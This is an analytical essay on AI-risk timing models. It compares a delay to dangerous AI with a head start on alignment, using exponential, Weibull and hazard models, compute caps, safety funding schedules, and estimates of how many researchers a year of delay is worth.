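A modeller can easily mistake a rescaling for a shift. Suppose that S, the time until alignment is solved, and C, the time until dangerous AI arrives, are independent and exponential, with means of 20 and 10 years. The risk that C comes first is 20/(20 + 10) = 66.7%. To test a year of delay, a modeller raises the mean of C from 10 to 11 and gets 20/31 = 64.5%, a drop of 2.15 points. To test a year's head start on alignment, the modeller lowers the mean of S from 20 to 19 and gets 19/29 = 65.5%, a drop of 1.15 points. Delay seems nearly twice as good as a head start, but only because changing the means rescaled C by 10% and S by 5%. Adding a year to every value of C or subtracting a year from every value of S would cut the risk equally.

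The calculations are right, but neither describes a gain of one year. An exponential distribution has a single parameter, so changing its mean rescales every date. Raising the mean of C from 10 to 11 multiplies each capability date by 1.1, which delays dangerous AI by about five weeks if it was due in year 1 and by three years if it was due in year 30. Lowering the mean of S from 20 to 19 is a speed-up of only about 5.3%, so it reduces risk less than the 10% change to C. Changing both means by the same factor reduces risk equally. Lowering the mean of S to 20/1.1 = 18.2 gives a risk of 64.5%, the same as raising the mean of C to 11.

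A one-year shift on either side cuts the risk by 3.25 points, to 63.4%. The rescalings achieve less because, when both dates are exponentially distributed, near ties come early, at 6.7 years on average. By the conversion formula, a 10% rescaling is worth only about two thirds of a year, and a 5.3% rescaling about a third of a year.

If a modeller moves the median of a lognormal, or of another distribution that forecasters often use for waiting times, and keeps its shape fixed, the change multiplies every waiting time by the same factor instead of shifting it by a fixed number of years. Bell curves don't have this problem because their mean and spread are separate parameters, so raising the mean alone shifts the whole curve. A simulation can avoid the problem by adding 1 to every random draw of C, or subtracting 1 from every draw of S, and leaving the distributions unchanged.

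### Speed changes that start late or end early

Most policies do not last for ever. To handle a temporary change, count progress in years of work at the planned speed. If v(u) is the speed of research at time u as a multiple of the planned speed, then the work done by time t is

∫ v(u) du, from 0 to t,

and dangerous AI arrives when this total reaches C.

Statisticians use the same integral in medicine and engineering. In *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* (2020), a patient's chance of surviving to time t under a treatment whose strength changes equals an untreated patient's chance of surviving to the time given by the integral. *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data* (2019) describes a version in which a product fails when its cumulative exposure to wear reaches a threshold that varies randomly from unit to unit. For AI, research takes the place of wear, and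 the threshold is the unknown amount of research still needed to reach dangerous AI.

Suppose a policy slows capability research by 20% for three years and then lapses. Researchers do 2.4 years' worth of planned work in that time, so they fall 0.6 years behind schedule and stay 0.6 years behind. A programme that makes safety research 20% faster for three years completes 3.6 years' worth of work, which leaves alignment 0.6 years ahead. If dangerous AI was originally due after year 3, each policy shifts its timeline by the full 0.6 years, so they cut risk equally.

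If a policy changes speed for a fixed calendar period, slowing dangerous AI by 20% cuts risk as much as speeding up alignment by 20%. Permanent changes match when their speed multipliers are reciprocals, such as 0.8 for dangerous AI and 1.25 for alignment. A permanent slowdown has a larger effect because it also lengthens the period over which it operates.

While the policy is in force, the slowdown does slightly better. Suppose dangerous AI is due in year 2 and alignment in year 2.45. The slowdown delays dangerous AI to year 2.5, after alignment. The speed-up brings alignment forward only to year 2.04, still after dangerous AI. In the bell-curve example, dangerous AI arrives before year 3 in only about 1% of worlds, so this difference hardly matters, and either policy lowers the risk from 65.5% to about 61%. Keeping safety research 20% faster permanently would lower it to 50%. The gain from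 a temporary change depends on the percentage multiplied by the number of years, so 60% for one year or 6% for ten years gives the same 0.6 years as 20% for three, provided the race is not decided before the policy ends.

Policies can also start late. Sunami and Hattori (2024), in *Semiparametric Piecewise Accelerated Failure Time Model*, study cancer immunotherapy drugs, which take time to work. In their model, a patient who would have died before the drug begins to work gains nothing, and for everyone else the drug multiplies the time remaining after that point. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate and then halves the speed of capability research would behave the same way. Dangerous AI due in 18 months would arrive on schedule, while AI due in year 3 would arrive in year 4 and AI due in year 10 would arrive in year 18. A late start therefore means the policy has no effect when dangerous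 AI is due soonest. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a treaty that came into force at the end of 2028 would be too late to delay it.

Slower growth in computing power would also delay later milestones by more, according to a forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of this "time horizon", so each doubling takes twice as long. OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. Under those forecasts, agents that can do a month-long task with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that can do one with an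 80% success rate arrive seven years late. No single number of years therefore describes the slowdown.

Their model assumes that computing power limits progress and that more research labour, human or AI, would not speed it up. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which makes that assumption hard to believe now. The model's dates are probably much too late, but the pattern of growing delays does not depend on them.

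### A percentage of what?

Regulators can't directly control the speed of research. Current proposals restrict compute, the specialised chips that AI companies use for research, training and serving customers. Cutting compute by a given percentage doesn't slow research by the same percentage.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Research speed in the model depends on research compute raised to some power. If the power is one half, a 15% cut in research compute slows research by only 8%, and halving the speed requires a 75% cut.

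Gan's laboratory also has more compute every month, with the total doubling every six months, so halving its speed doesn't double the time it needs. The time would double if speed depended only on how far the research had got, because every stage would take twice as long. But a slowed laboratory reaches each stage later, when it has more chips and so works faster. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, growth in compute alone doubles that speed every year. Halving the speed at every moment would then make the final milestone arrive after 26.6 months instead of 18, a delay of 8.6 months rather than the 18 months that doubling the time would add. The delay could never exceed a year, however distant the milestone, because the half-speed laboratory always works as fast as the full-speed one did twelve months earlier.

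On a path that grows this quickly, a permanent percentage cut ends up looking like a shift. Gan also describes a policy that produces an exact shift, in which the laboratory does no capability research for a year and then resumes. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so it can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It reaches every milestone exactly twelve months late and can spend the rest of its compute on safety research or customers.

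In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on capability research from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company now spends 64% of its compute on capability research. If speed follows the square root of compute, cutting that share to 15% slightly more than halves speed. With Gan's rate of growth, this would delay a milestone 18 months away by about nine months, and the delay could never exceed about twelve and a half months, however distant the milestone. That is close to Larsen and Dean's figure, though the agreement may be partly luck, because the square-root rule is an assumption and the 64% is only an example. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want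 governments to use it to set up something more durable.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes another drawback of percentage caps. Holding capability research to a constant share of compute gains most of its time at low levels of capability, because AI progress accelerates and so spends longest on the early stages. The paper favors gaining time late, when the risk is higher and smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. In a pure deadline model, it doesn't matter when the time is gained, as long as the same number of years has accumulated by the dangerous threshold.

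One alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago. The AI Futures Project expects this lag to gain more time at high levels of capability and in worlds where AI would otherwise improve very fast. A percentage cut, by contrast, adds the least time in worlds with the least time left. If near ties are concentrated in fast worlds, the lag could save more of them than a percentage cut that adds the same time on average.

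### Shifts, stretches and hazards

Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, has separate tools for effects that add a fixed amount of time (a shift) and effects that multiply it (a stretch). *Randomization inference for treatment effects on survival outcomes* (D'Agostino McGowan, Rigdon and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds to a trial in which 641 people with cystic fibrosis took either the drug rhDNase or a placebo. The outcome was the time until their lung symptoms first flared up. If the drug's effect is a shift, the best estimate is that it delays a flare-up by 50 days (95% confidence interval 17 to 73). If the effect is a stretch, the best estimate is that it multiplies the time by 1.55 (1.14 to 1.89).

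The shift and the stretch agree only for a patient whose symptoms would have flared up on about day 91. A patient due to flare up on day 30 would do so on day 80 under the shift and day 47 under the stretch. For a patient due on day 150, the shift gives day 200 and the stretch gives day 233. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues moved the placebo group's survival curve both ways, and the stretched version matched the treated patients better. Nobody can run that test on an AI policy, because we can't observe the same world without the policy, so we have to judge whether it is closer to a shift or a stretch from how it works.

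The third tool acts on the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that an event, here the arrival of dangerous AI, happens now if it has not happened yet. Cox's proportional hazards model, the standard method in medical trials, assumes that a treatment multiplies the hazard by the same number at all times. A policy might halve the hazard of dangerous AI at all times if many developers were each equally likely to stumble on it and the government closed half of them.

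Survival analysis papers use "acceleration factor" in opposite ways. *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (2020) defines a "survival time ratio" of 2 as a doubling of the expected time, and calls the same effect an "acceleration factor" of 0.5. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues use "acceleration factor" for the multiplier on time, so their 1.55 means that flare-ups come later. Anyone who borrows a figure from this literature should check whether a factor above 1 means a longer or shorter time.

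Halving the speed halves the hazard only if the hazard is constant over time, as it is when the date follows an exponential distribution. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues derive the general relationship for the Weibull distribution, a common model of failure times in which the hazard can rise or fall with age. If a policy multiplies every date by ρ, it multiplies the hazard by ρ^(−γ), where γ is the distribution's shape parameter.

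Suppose the capability date has a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2 and a median of 10 years. The hazard then rises in proportion to time, so if dangerous AI has not yet arrived, it is twice as likely to arrive in a given month of year 10 as in a given month of year 5. Halving the speed of capability research doubles every date, which divides the hazard at any given time by 2² = 4. Halving the hazard multiplies every date by only √2, or about 1.41. The table shows the dates by which dangerous AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the risk if the alignment date is independent of the capability date and exponential with a mean of 10 years.

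| Change to the capability date | 10% | 50% | 90% | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 years | 10.0 years | 18.2 years | 39.6% |
| Ten-year delay | 13.9 years | 20.0 years | 28.2 years | 14.6% |
| Half the speed | 7.8 years | 20.0 years | 36.5 years | 19.5% |
| Half the hazard | 5.5 years | 14.1 years | 25.8 years | 28.9% |

The ten-year delay and the halved speed give the same median arrival date for dangerous AI, but the delay reduces risk more because it adds more time in scenarios where dangerous AI would arrive early. Halving the speed adds only a few years in those scenarios.

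Doubling the hazard of the alignment date and halving the hazard of the capability date don't necessarily cut risk equally either. Doubling the alignment hazard lowers the risk to 19.5%, as does doubling the speed of safety research, while halving the capability hazard lowers it only to 28.9%. A ten-year head start for alignment would lower it to 14.6%. Doubling the alignment hazard tends to settle the race early, while dangerous AI is still unlikely to arrive. Halving the capability hazard leaves the race open for longer, into the years when the risk of dangerous AI has grown. The two changes are guaranteed to have the same effect only if the two hazards stay in the same proportion over time, as they do when both dates are exponentially distributed.

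Hazard ratios have a further weakness, which *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) describes for medical studies. The hazard in year 5 covers only the cases that have lasted until then, and a treatment changes which cases those are. Suppose that dangerous AI is easy to build in half of all worlds, with a hazard of 50% a year, and hard to build in the other half, with a hazard of 5% a year. A policy halves the hazard in every world. At the start, the policy also halves the average hazard, but by year 5 the average with the policy is 86% of the average without it. The policy still halves the hazard in every world, but more of the easy worlds are still waiting for dangerous AI, which raises the average. Someone who compared arrival rates in year 5 would conclude that the policy had little effect. Because the hazard within each world is constant,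 the policy also doubles every capability date. This description stays accurate throughout, since the median date over all the worlds doubles, as does every other percentile.

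## What if safety effort grows, or surges near the deadline?

Delays and head starts are changes to dates, but funders and researchers can't change dates directly. They can only add work, and the date alignment is solved depends on how much work the problem needs and how fast people do it.

To put work into the deadline model, let a(t) be the world's safety effort at time t, as a multiple of today's yearly effort. One unit of work is then what the world does in a year at today's pace. The stock of safety work, A(t), is the total that people do between today and time t. Solving alignment takes an unknown amount, W, and the alignment date S is the moment when the stock reaches W. If the stock never gets that far, S is infinite. Catastrophe happens if the stock is still too small on the day dangerous AI arrives, so

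risk = P(W > A(C)).

A one-year delay gives researchers until C + 1, so catastrophe requires W > A(C + 1). With a one-year head start, the stock reaches every level a year earlier, so at time t it is A(t + 1) instead of A(t). At the deadline C it is A(C + 1), and the condition for catastrophe is the same. The two policies therefore cut risk equally under any pattern of effort, provided the delay does not itself change how hard people work.

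### How much work a year contains

Suppose effort is one unit a year today and grows as e^(0.2t), or about 22% a year, and that dangerous AI is due in year 10. By then the stock is

A(10) = (e² − 1)/0.2 = 31.9 units.

A year's delay raises total safety work to A(11) = 40.1, adding 8.2 units, or about eight times what the world now does in a year. A year's head start has to add the same 8.2 units by year 10. In this example A(t + 1) equals 1.1 + 1.22 × A(t), so the head start means doing 1.1 extra units of work immediately, then keeping effort 22% above plan until dangerous AI arrives.

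Most people mean much less than that by an extra year of safety research. Funding one more year at today's level adds one unit of work. Around year 10 the world does that much work in seven weeks, so the funding is worth a seven-week delay. A permanent 10% rise in effort adds 3.2 units by year 10, which is worth a delay of about five months.

The difference between a year of funding and a year of delay depends on how fast safety effort grows. The effective altruism movement supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. It has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The table fixes the arrival of dangerous AI at year 10 and varies how fast effort grows.

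| Yearly growth in effort | Work added by a year's delay | Delay worth one extra unit today | Delay worth 10% more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 units | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 2.7 units | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 22% | 8.2 units | 1.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 25% | 10.4 units | 1.3 months | 4.6 months |

In the first row, a year of research and a year of delay are equivalent. Some published models assume something close to this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory that keeps its usual safety share and has a constant "safety yield" gains the same amount of safety knowledge every month, so a month of delay adds one ordinary month of learning whenever it comes. Gan (2026) states the underlying assumption explicitly in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where learning depends on the share of compute that goes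 to safety and not on the amount. After 18 months, a laboratory in that model has eight times as many chips and still learns no faster. That seems too pessimistic for research that runs on experiments, and if it is, the last months before the deadline are worth more than these models imply.

### The same unit of work is worth more when time is short

In the growth example, one extra unit of work today gains less time the later dangerous AI is due. It is equivalent to a nine-month delay if dangerous AI is due in a year, four months if it is due in year 5, seven weeks in year 10 and about one week in year 20. If dangerous AI is due soon, effort is still low, so one unit is a large part of the work researchers will do before the deadline.

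To calculate risk from the amount of work done, we need a guess about W. Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggests in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise very roughly with the logarithm of the work done. We therefore assume that W is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10 units, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The risk is then 1 − log₁₀(A(C))/3, which gives the following figures.

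| Policy | Risk if dangerous AI is due in year 10 | Risk if it is due in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 87.0% |
| One extra unit of work today | 49.4% | 82.0% |
| 10% more effort from today | 48.5% | 85.6% |
| One-year delay or one-year head start | 46.6% | 79.5% |

With ten years to go, a year of delay cuts risk seven times as much as a year of funding at today's level, but with two years to go it cuts risk only one and a half times as much. A year of delay also cuts risk more in absolute terms when the deadline is near. It adds only 1.7 units of work instead of 8.2, but the existing stock is only 2.5 units. The two-year case is the relevant one for someone who accepts the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. For that person, paying for more research now is a much better substitute for delay than it is for someone who expects dangerous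 AI in the late 2030s.

The 10% rise in effort cuts risk by 1.4 points in both columns, because multiplying the stock by 1.1 adds the same amount to its logarithm however large the stock is.

### When people work harder because the deadline is near

Effort could also rise because danger looks closer, whatever the calendar date. Suppose people do one unit of safety work a year with ten years left, and effort grows by the same 22% a year to reach 7.4 units a year at the deadline. If nobody moves the deadline, the stock of safety work on the last day is 31.9 units, as before.

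Suppose a government announces today that dangerous AI will be delayed by a year. With eleven years left, people feel less urgency. Effort drops to 0.82 units a year and takes a year to climb back to 1. From then on, everything happens as it would have without the delay, but a year later. The delay therefore adds one year, in which people do 0.9 units of work.

If the delay instead comes as a surprise on the last day, effort is already at its peak, and a year at that pace would add 7.4 units. But in this model, people who hear of a delay go back to their pace of a year earlier and then speed up again, so the extra year repeats the one they just worked through. That year adds 6.7 units if the delay is announced on the last day and 2.5 if it is announced in year 5.

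With the same guess about W, the delay announced today cuts risk by 0.4 percentage points, and the surprise delay on the last day cuts it by 3.0. The announced delay does so little because it also delays alignment, so it is not a shift. In a world where alignment was due in year 8, it now arrives in year 8.8. A true head start of one year would cut risk several times as much as the announced delay.

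A government can't plan a pause that will surprise it, but it can come close by committing to pause when evaluators find a specified danger sign. Nobody knows the date of such a pause in advance, so nobody can slow down to match. Announcing a pause early also has an advantage that the model leaves out, since a team that knows it has another year can start a year-long experiment.

Money alone may not produce the surge. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects talented people to be scarcer than funds. New researchers need training, and few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. Effort near the deadline would then peak lower than you would expect from funders' budgets, and an extra year would add less work than the 7.4 units in the example, though it would also give new researchers time to become useful.

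### Is a year later worth two years now?

In 2023, in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post that opposes advancing AI capabilities for the sake of safety, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used rising safety effort to argue that faster AI progress does less harm than it seems to. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on investment, computing power and the supply of trained people, and a good demonstration speeds these up by less than a year. The world would lose a year now and later regain half of it. If rising effort makes a later year worth twice as much as a year now, the two cancel out.

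Christiano thought later years were worth considerably more, because safety investment rises as the danger becomes more immediate and research on more advanced systems is more useful. He estimated that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the catastrophe. Even so, he concluded that faster AI progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

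In the growth example, whether the trade helps depends on why effort rises. If effort rises because the deadline is near, giving up a calm year loses 1.1 units of work and an extra half-year at peak effort adds 3.7, for a net gain of 2.6. Regaining only eight weeks at peak effort would make up for the lost year. If effort follows the calendar, the trade just brings dangerous AI forward from year 10 to year 9.5, and researchers do 3.5 fewer units of work before it arrives. Both causes probably operate. The movement's compound growth would continue without any new alarm about AI, but governments are likely to act mostly when AI frightens them.

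The argument also assumes that the half-year is actually regained. Another participant in the discussion, from the research group AI Impacts, described preliminary work on data from AI and other technologies in which a large advance had no visible effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. Christiano's view implies that progress should slow after such an advance. The dataset was small and the analysis was not rigorous, so this is weak evidence. If no time is regained, the trade loses a full year, whatever later years are worth.

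Another comment in the same discussion puts the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month at about ten times the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. This is consistent with the equality, because the two shifts are not of equal length. The commenter reasoned that safety research is only one of perhaps ten kinds of useful preparation, and that a month's delay gives all of them another month. An extra month of safety research therefore adds only a tenth of a month's work towards W, while a full month's head start would take an extra month's progress in all ten. The commenter also guessed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings dangerous AI closer, with the rest coming from factors such as better chips and experience with products. If both guesses are right, a month of faster capabilities research moves C by less than 0.3 months and a month of faster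 safety research moves S by 0.1, so the harm is less than three times the benefit.

### When later work builds on earlier work

So far we have assumed that a unit of work adds the same amount to the stock whenever people do it and doesn't affect anyone else's work. This undervalues early work if researchers train their successors or open up questions that others later answer.

Suppose the stock grows by 22% a year because of the work already in it. If effort has always grown at this rate, people have done five units of work to date and will add 1.1 next year. Adding those 1.1 units today would bring the stock to the level it would otherwise reach in a year. Because its growth depends only on its size, it would stay exactly a year ahead, so A(t) becomes A(t + 1), a strict head start of one year. If later work did not build on them, the same 1.1 units would be worth less than eight weeks.

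The original post makes a similar point about capabilities, arguing that a small push early on an exponential curve grows into a large one and so brings catastrophe significantly sooner. One commenter pointed out that, even with compounding, a push worth a month of everyone's progress brings every later milestone forward by only a month. Another suspected that faster-than-exponential growth might behave differently, but the same rule holds as long as the growth rate depends only on the level already reached, because a field that jumps to next month's level then grows as it would have from next month on. The rule fails when growth also depends on something with its own timetable, such as the supply of chips or a government's budget cycle.

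Early work could matter even more if it makes people better at directing AI systems later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* treats the research people do today as somewhat marginal if AI output simply adds to human output. If AI instead multiplies human skill, each unit of skill that researchers build now could yield ten times as much at "crunch time". In the growth example, one unit of work today would then count as ten, more than the 8.2 units that a year's delay adds. But the same multiplier would also raise the output of the extra year, so early research would not necessarily be the better choice.

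Gan also favors early safety work, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, danger is present throughout the 18 months the laboratory takes to reach AI that beats top experts, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger. Taking extra compute from customers and spending relatively more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In a pure deadline model, the extra protection before C has no value, since only the stock of safety knowledge at C matters.

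### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt considers whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives within two decades or in the five decades after that. The report uses two models that deliberately err in opposite directions. Work today has no effect on future work in the first model, and keeps compounding in the second.

In the first model, an extra unit of work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one is the product of three ratios: how likely the early scenario is compared with the later one, how relevant today's work would be to the early scenario compared with the later one, and how many times as much work the later scenario will receive. The median estimates Cotton-Barratt collected from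 colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which make work on the early scenario 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

In the second model, a 1% increase in the stock today always remains a 1% increase. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on how much is still to come. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. Work on the early scenario is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one, so work on the later one is about 1.5 times as valuable.

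Estimates of the same ratio varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for total work, and Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion. The probabilities are also out of date. The early window ran from 2015 to 2035, and the current Metaculus median for general AI falls inside it, which makes the early scenario more likely than the later one. The second model favours early-scenario work if that scenario is more than a third as likely as the later one. With equal probabilities and the other medians unchanged, the first model favours early-scenario work 15 to 1 and the second 3 to 1.

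Neither model includes a delay, but one is easy to add. In the first model, a year's delay adds as many units of work as the world does in the last year, so it counts for more than a unit of work today by the factor by which effort has grown. A strict head start would still match the delay. In the second model, ordinary work can match it too. The chance of success depends on the logarithm of a stock that grows exponentially, and a year's growth adds the same amount to that logarithm whether researchers add it today or gain it through delay. With 22% growth and W spread over three powers of ten, adding a year's growth today or delaying by a year cuts risk by 2.9 percentage points at any deadline.

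### Spending a fixed fund before an unknown date

Donors can save money, unlike labour. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models this by treating all safety donors as a single fund that decides, once a decade for two centuries, how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The time until AGI and the total research spending needed to make it safe both follow lognormal distributions, whose long tails allow either to be ten times its median. If the fund has spent enough when AGI arrives, the outcome is good, with a value equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital, and otherwise everyone dies.

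With a median AGI date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a century away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median only ten years away, it spends 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% if AGI has not arrived. An earlier version, which gave no value to leftover money, spent much more and in some conditions spent everything at once. So when leftover money had value, even short timelines justified only modest yearly spending.

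The chance of catastrophe in this model is P(W > A(C)), with W measured in money, so a delay and a head start of equal length cut it equally if the spending plan stays the same. The outcomes aren't equally good, because a delay also changes how much capital remains when AGI arrives. A fund that used the model to set its spending would respond to a delay by spending more slowly, since the median AGI date would be later. The unspent money would not be lost, as a researcher's calm year is, because it would earn another year's return and buy more research later.

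Dickens tried a version of the model in which labour can either do research or recruit more labour. With 1% of the required labour available today, a 20% return on recruiting and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens was unsure that this modelled labour correctly. Taken literally, the result is an extreme case of growing effort, in which doing a year of direct research today means giving up a great deal of research later.

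Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, give the fund two things to buy: research, and influence over the developers of AGI. Money that the fund does not spend grows, at first by 20% a year. Ignoring influence, the stock of research R changes according to

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λR,

where x is yearly spending. The exponent η measures diminishing returns, and Cook's guess of 0.3 means that doubling the spending produces only 23% more research. The exponent α says whether past research makes new research cheaper (α above 0) or more expensive (α below 0). Cook chose 0, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 1. At α = 1 with steady spending, the stock drives its own growth and a year's progress today is a strict head start of one year. At the central guess of 0, early work gives later work no help. The interval therefore covers almost everything from the case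 where a unit of work today is worth a year to cases where it is worth only weeks.

The last term accounts for research losing value over time. Cook guessed that it loses about 3% a year, after estimating that between 1% and 30% of current work on language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. In the growth example, a 3% annual loss lowers the value of one extra unit of research today from seven weeks of delay to six. A 12% annual loss, which leaves only 1% by 2050, lowers it to about three weeks. A strict head start and a delay still match, because both are defined by when the stock of research reaches each level, after any losses.

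Cook and Corlouer model the chance that AGI goes well as an S-shaped function of the combined stock of research and influence. This is equivalent to treating W as unknown, with the chance of success at a given stock equal to the probability that W is no larger. They looked for the spending plan with the highest total chance of success. If safety was hard, the best plan spent an average of about 35% of the fund a year over the rest of the 2020s with a median AGI date of 2030, and about 6.5% with a median of 2050. The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time. The best plan did 39% better than a constant 4% a year with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a 2050 median and hard safety. These figures depend on around 40 inputs, some of which Cook set after only about five minutes' thought.

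Funding decisions in the model don't affect the date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer thought that funders' ability to delay it was too small to matter much, at least if AGI was coming soon. If we add a delay by hand, it raises the stock exactly as much as an equal head start. In the growth example, a year of either raises the chance of success from 50.1% to 53.4% before discounting. But the model also discounts later success by 2% a year to allow for other disasters, which cancels about a third of the gain from the delay and none of the gain from the head start.

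The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly how far away AGI is and rush to spend. If they can spend 10% of their money in a six-month alarm, the result is 36% better than with no alarm. If they can spend 20% in a year-long alarm, it is 56% better. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that when an alarm might come, the best plan involves spending more beforehand.

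A delay during such an alarm adds less research than the same amount of time at peak spending would, because the emergency money has to last longer. Suppose funders have a fixed sum to spend, returns to spending stay at η = 0.3, and a delay stretches the alarm from six months to a year. They spend half as much per month for twice as long, so the research they buy rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Six more months at the original spending rate would have doubled it.

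## How many extra researchers make a year?

The growth example measured work in units of what the whole world does in a year, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one person can do. One person's effect on S or C depends on how many others are working and whether they can divide the job among themselves.

### An extra year for everyone

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many alignment researchers should switch from alignment research to trying to delay AGI. They had in mind tests that reveal dangerous behaviour before a company deploys a model, experiments that make theoretical worries concrete for machine learning researchers, and meetings that build trust between rival laboratories. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing such work and recommended raising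 that share to 40 to 60%.

Their main reason was that an alignment researcher who works for another year adds one year of research, while a year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year. They also expected most progress to come from a few exceptional people, who might each be worth more than 50 to 100 median researchers. A median researcher who delays AGI gives those people more time.

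A commenter called Emrik turned this into a formula. Suppose p people work on alignment and n years remain before transformative AI. Someone of average ability who does alignment research for all that time contributes n years of work. If the same person could instead delay AI by m years, the field would gain m × p years of work. Buying time is therefore better if

m × p > n.

With 300 researchers, a person has to gain 1/300 of a year, or 1.2 days, for each year spent trying. That adds up to 12 days over a decade.

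Treating a year of delay as equal to a year's head start gives the same answer. Suppose alignment needs a fixed amount of work that people can divide freely, and 300 people would finish it in 10 years. One more researcher would bring the solution forward by 10/301 of a year, or about 12 days. At Emrik's break-even point, a person could delay dangerous AI by exactly as long as they could bring the alignment solution forward.

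The threshold is higher for better researchers. Suppose five of the 300 each produce as much as 50 median researchers, so the whole field produces as much as 545 median researchers. A median researcher then needs to gain only 0.7 days per year of effort, while each of the five needs to gain 33. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted the most promising people to stay in research, but admitted that it is extremely hard to identify them among the top tenth of junior researchers.

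A delay can also be shorter if it comes when alignment research is more productive. By one estimate, a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten years of research in 2022. If research during the delay is five times as productive as in the average year before it, the threshold falls from 1.2 days to about six hours.

### How far the argument stretches

Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spends on buying time produces 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. Ignoring the quality adjustment, in a field of 300 researchers, one researcher working on this for a year would delay AGI by 1.8 to 6.1 days.

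This calculation can't hold for as many people as they wanted to move. Going from 80% of the field in direct research to 50% means that 90 of 300 people switch. If each delayed AGI by 1.8 to 6.1 days a year, together they would delay it by 0.45 to 1.5 years each year. At the upper end, AGI's arrival date would move back by more than a year every year, so it would never arrive. Even at the lower end, 90 people would cut the speed of the whole AI industry by 45%. The first few people might do as well as the calculation suggests, but the returns would have to fall steeply after that, and Emrik expected diminishing returns too.

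The research they give up also becomes harder to replace as more of them switch. With ten years left, 240 researchers would do 2,400 person-years of work. If 90 left, the remaining 150 would need 16 years to do as much, so the 90 would have to gain six years between them. That is 2.4 days per person per year, compared with 1.5 days for the first person to switch.

The delay m can also be negative. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them keener to help build it. He thought some people should try to buy time but was terrified of a community of 10,000 attempting it. Another commenter pointed out that a failed research project usually harms nobody else, whereas clumsy outreach can make mainstream researchers less willing to listen to the next person. Suppose someone has a 55% chance of delaying AGI by five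 days a year and a 45% chance of hastening it by five. The expected delay is half a day, below the threshold of 1.2 days, even though the attempt is more likely to help than to harm.

### Thirty thousand people on the other side

Akash Wasil also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called Linch objected that perhaps 300 people were researching alignment while perhaps 30,000 were advancing AI capabilities. Linch argued that an average person would therefore have about a hundredth as much effect on the capability date as on the alignment date, and would need to be 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching.

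Emrik replied that the number of people on the other side cancels out, because it makes success less likely whichever job the person chooses. The break-even formula contains only the number of alignment researchers, the years left and the length of the delay. Linch answered that the two jobs don't face the same opposition. Laboratories would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, but delaying AGI goes against their interests, and persuading them to do so gets harder as more people have a stake in AGI.

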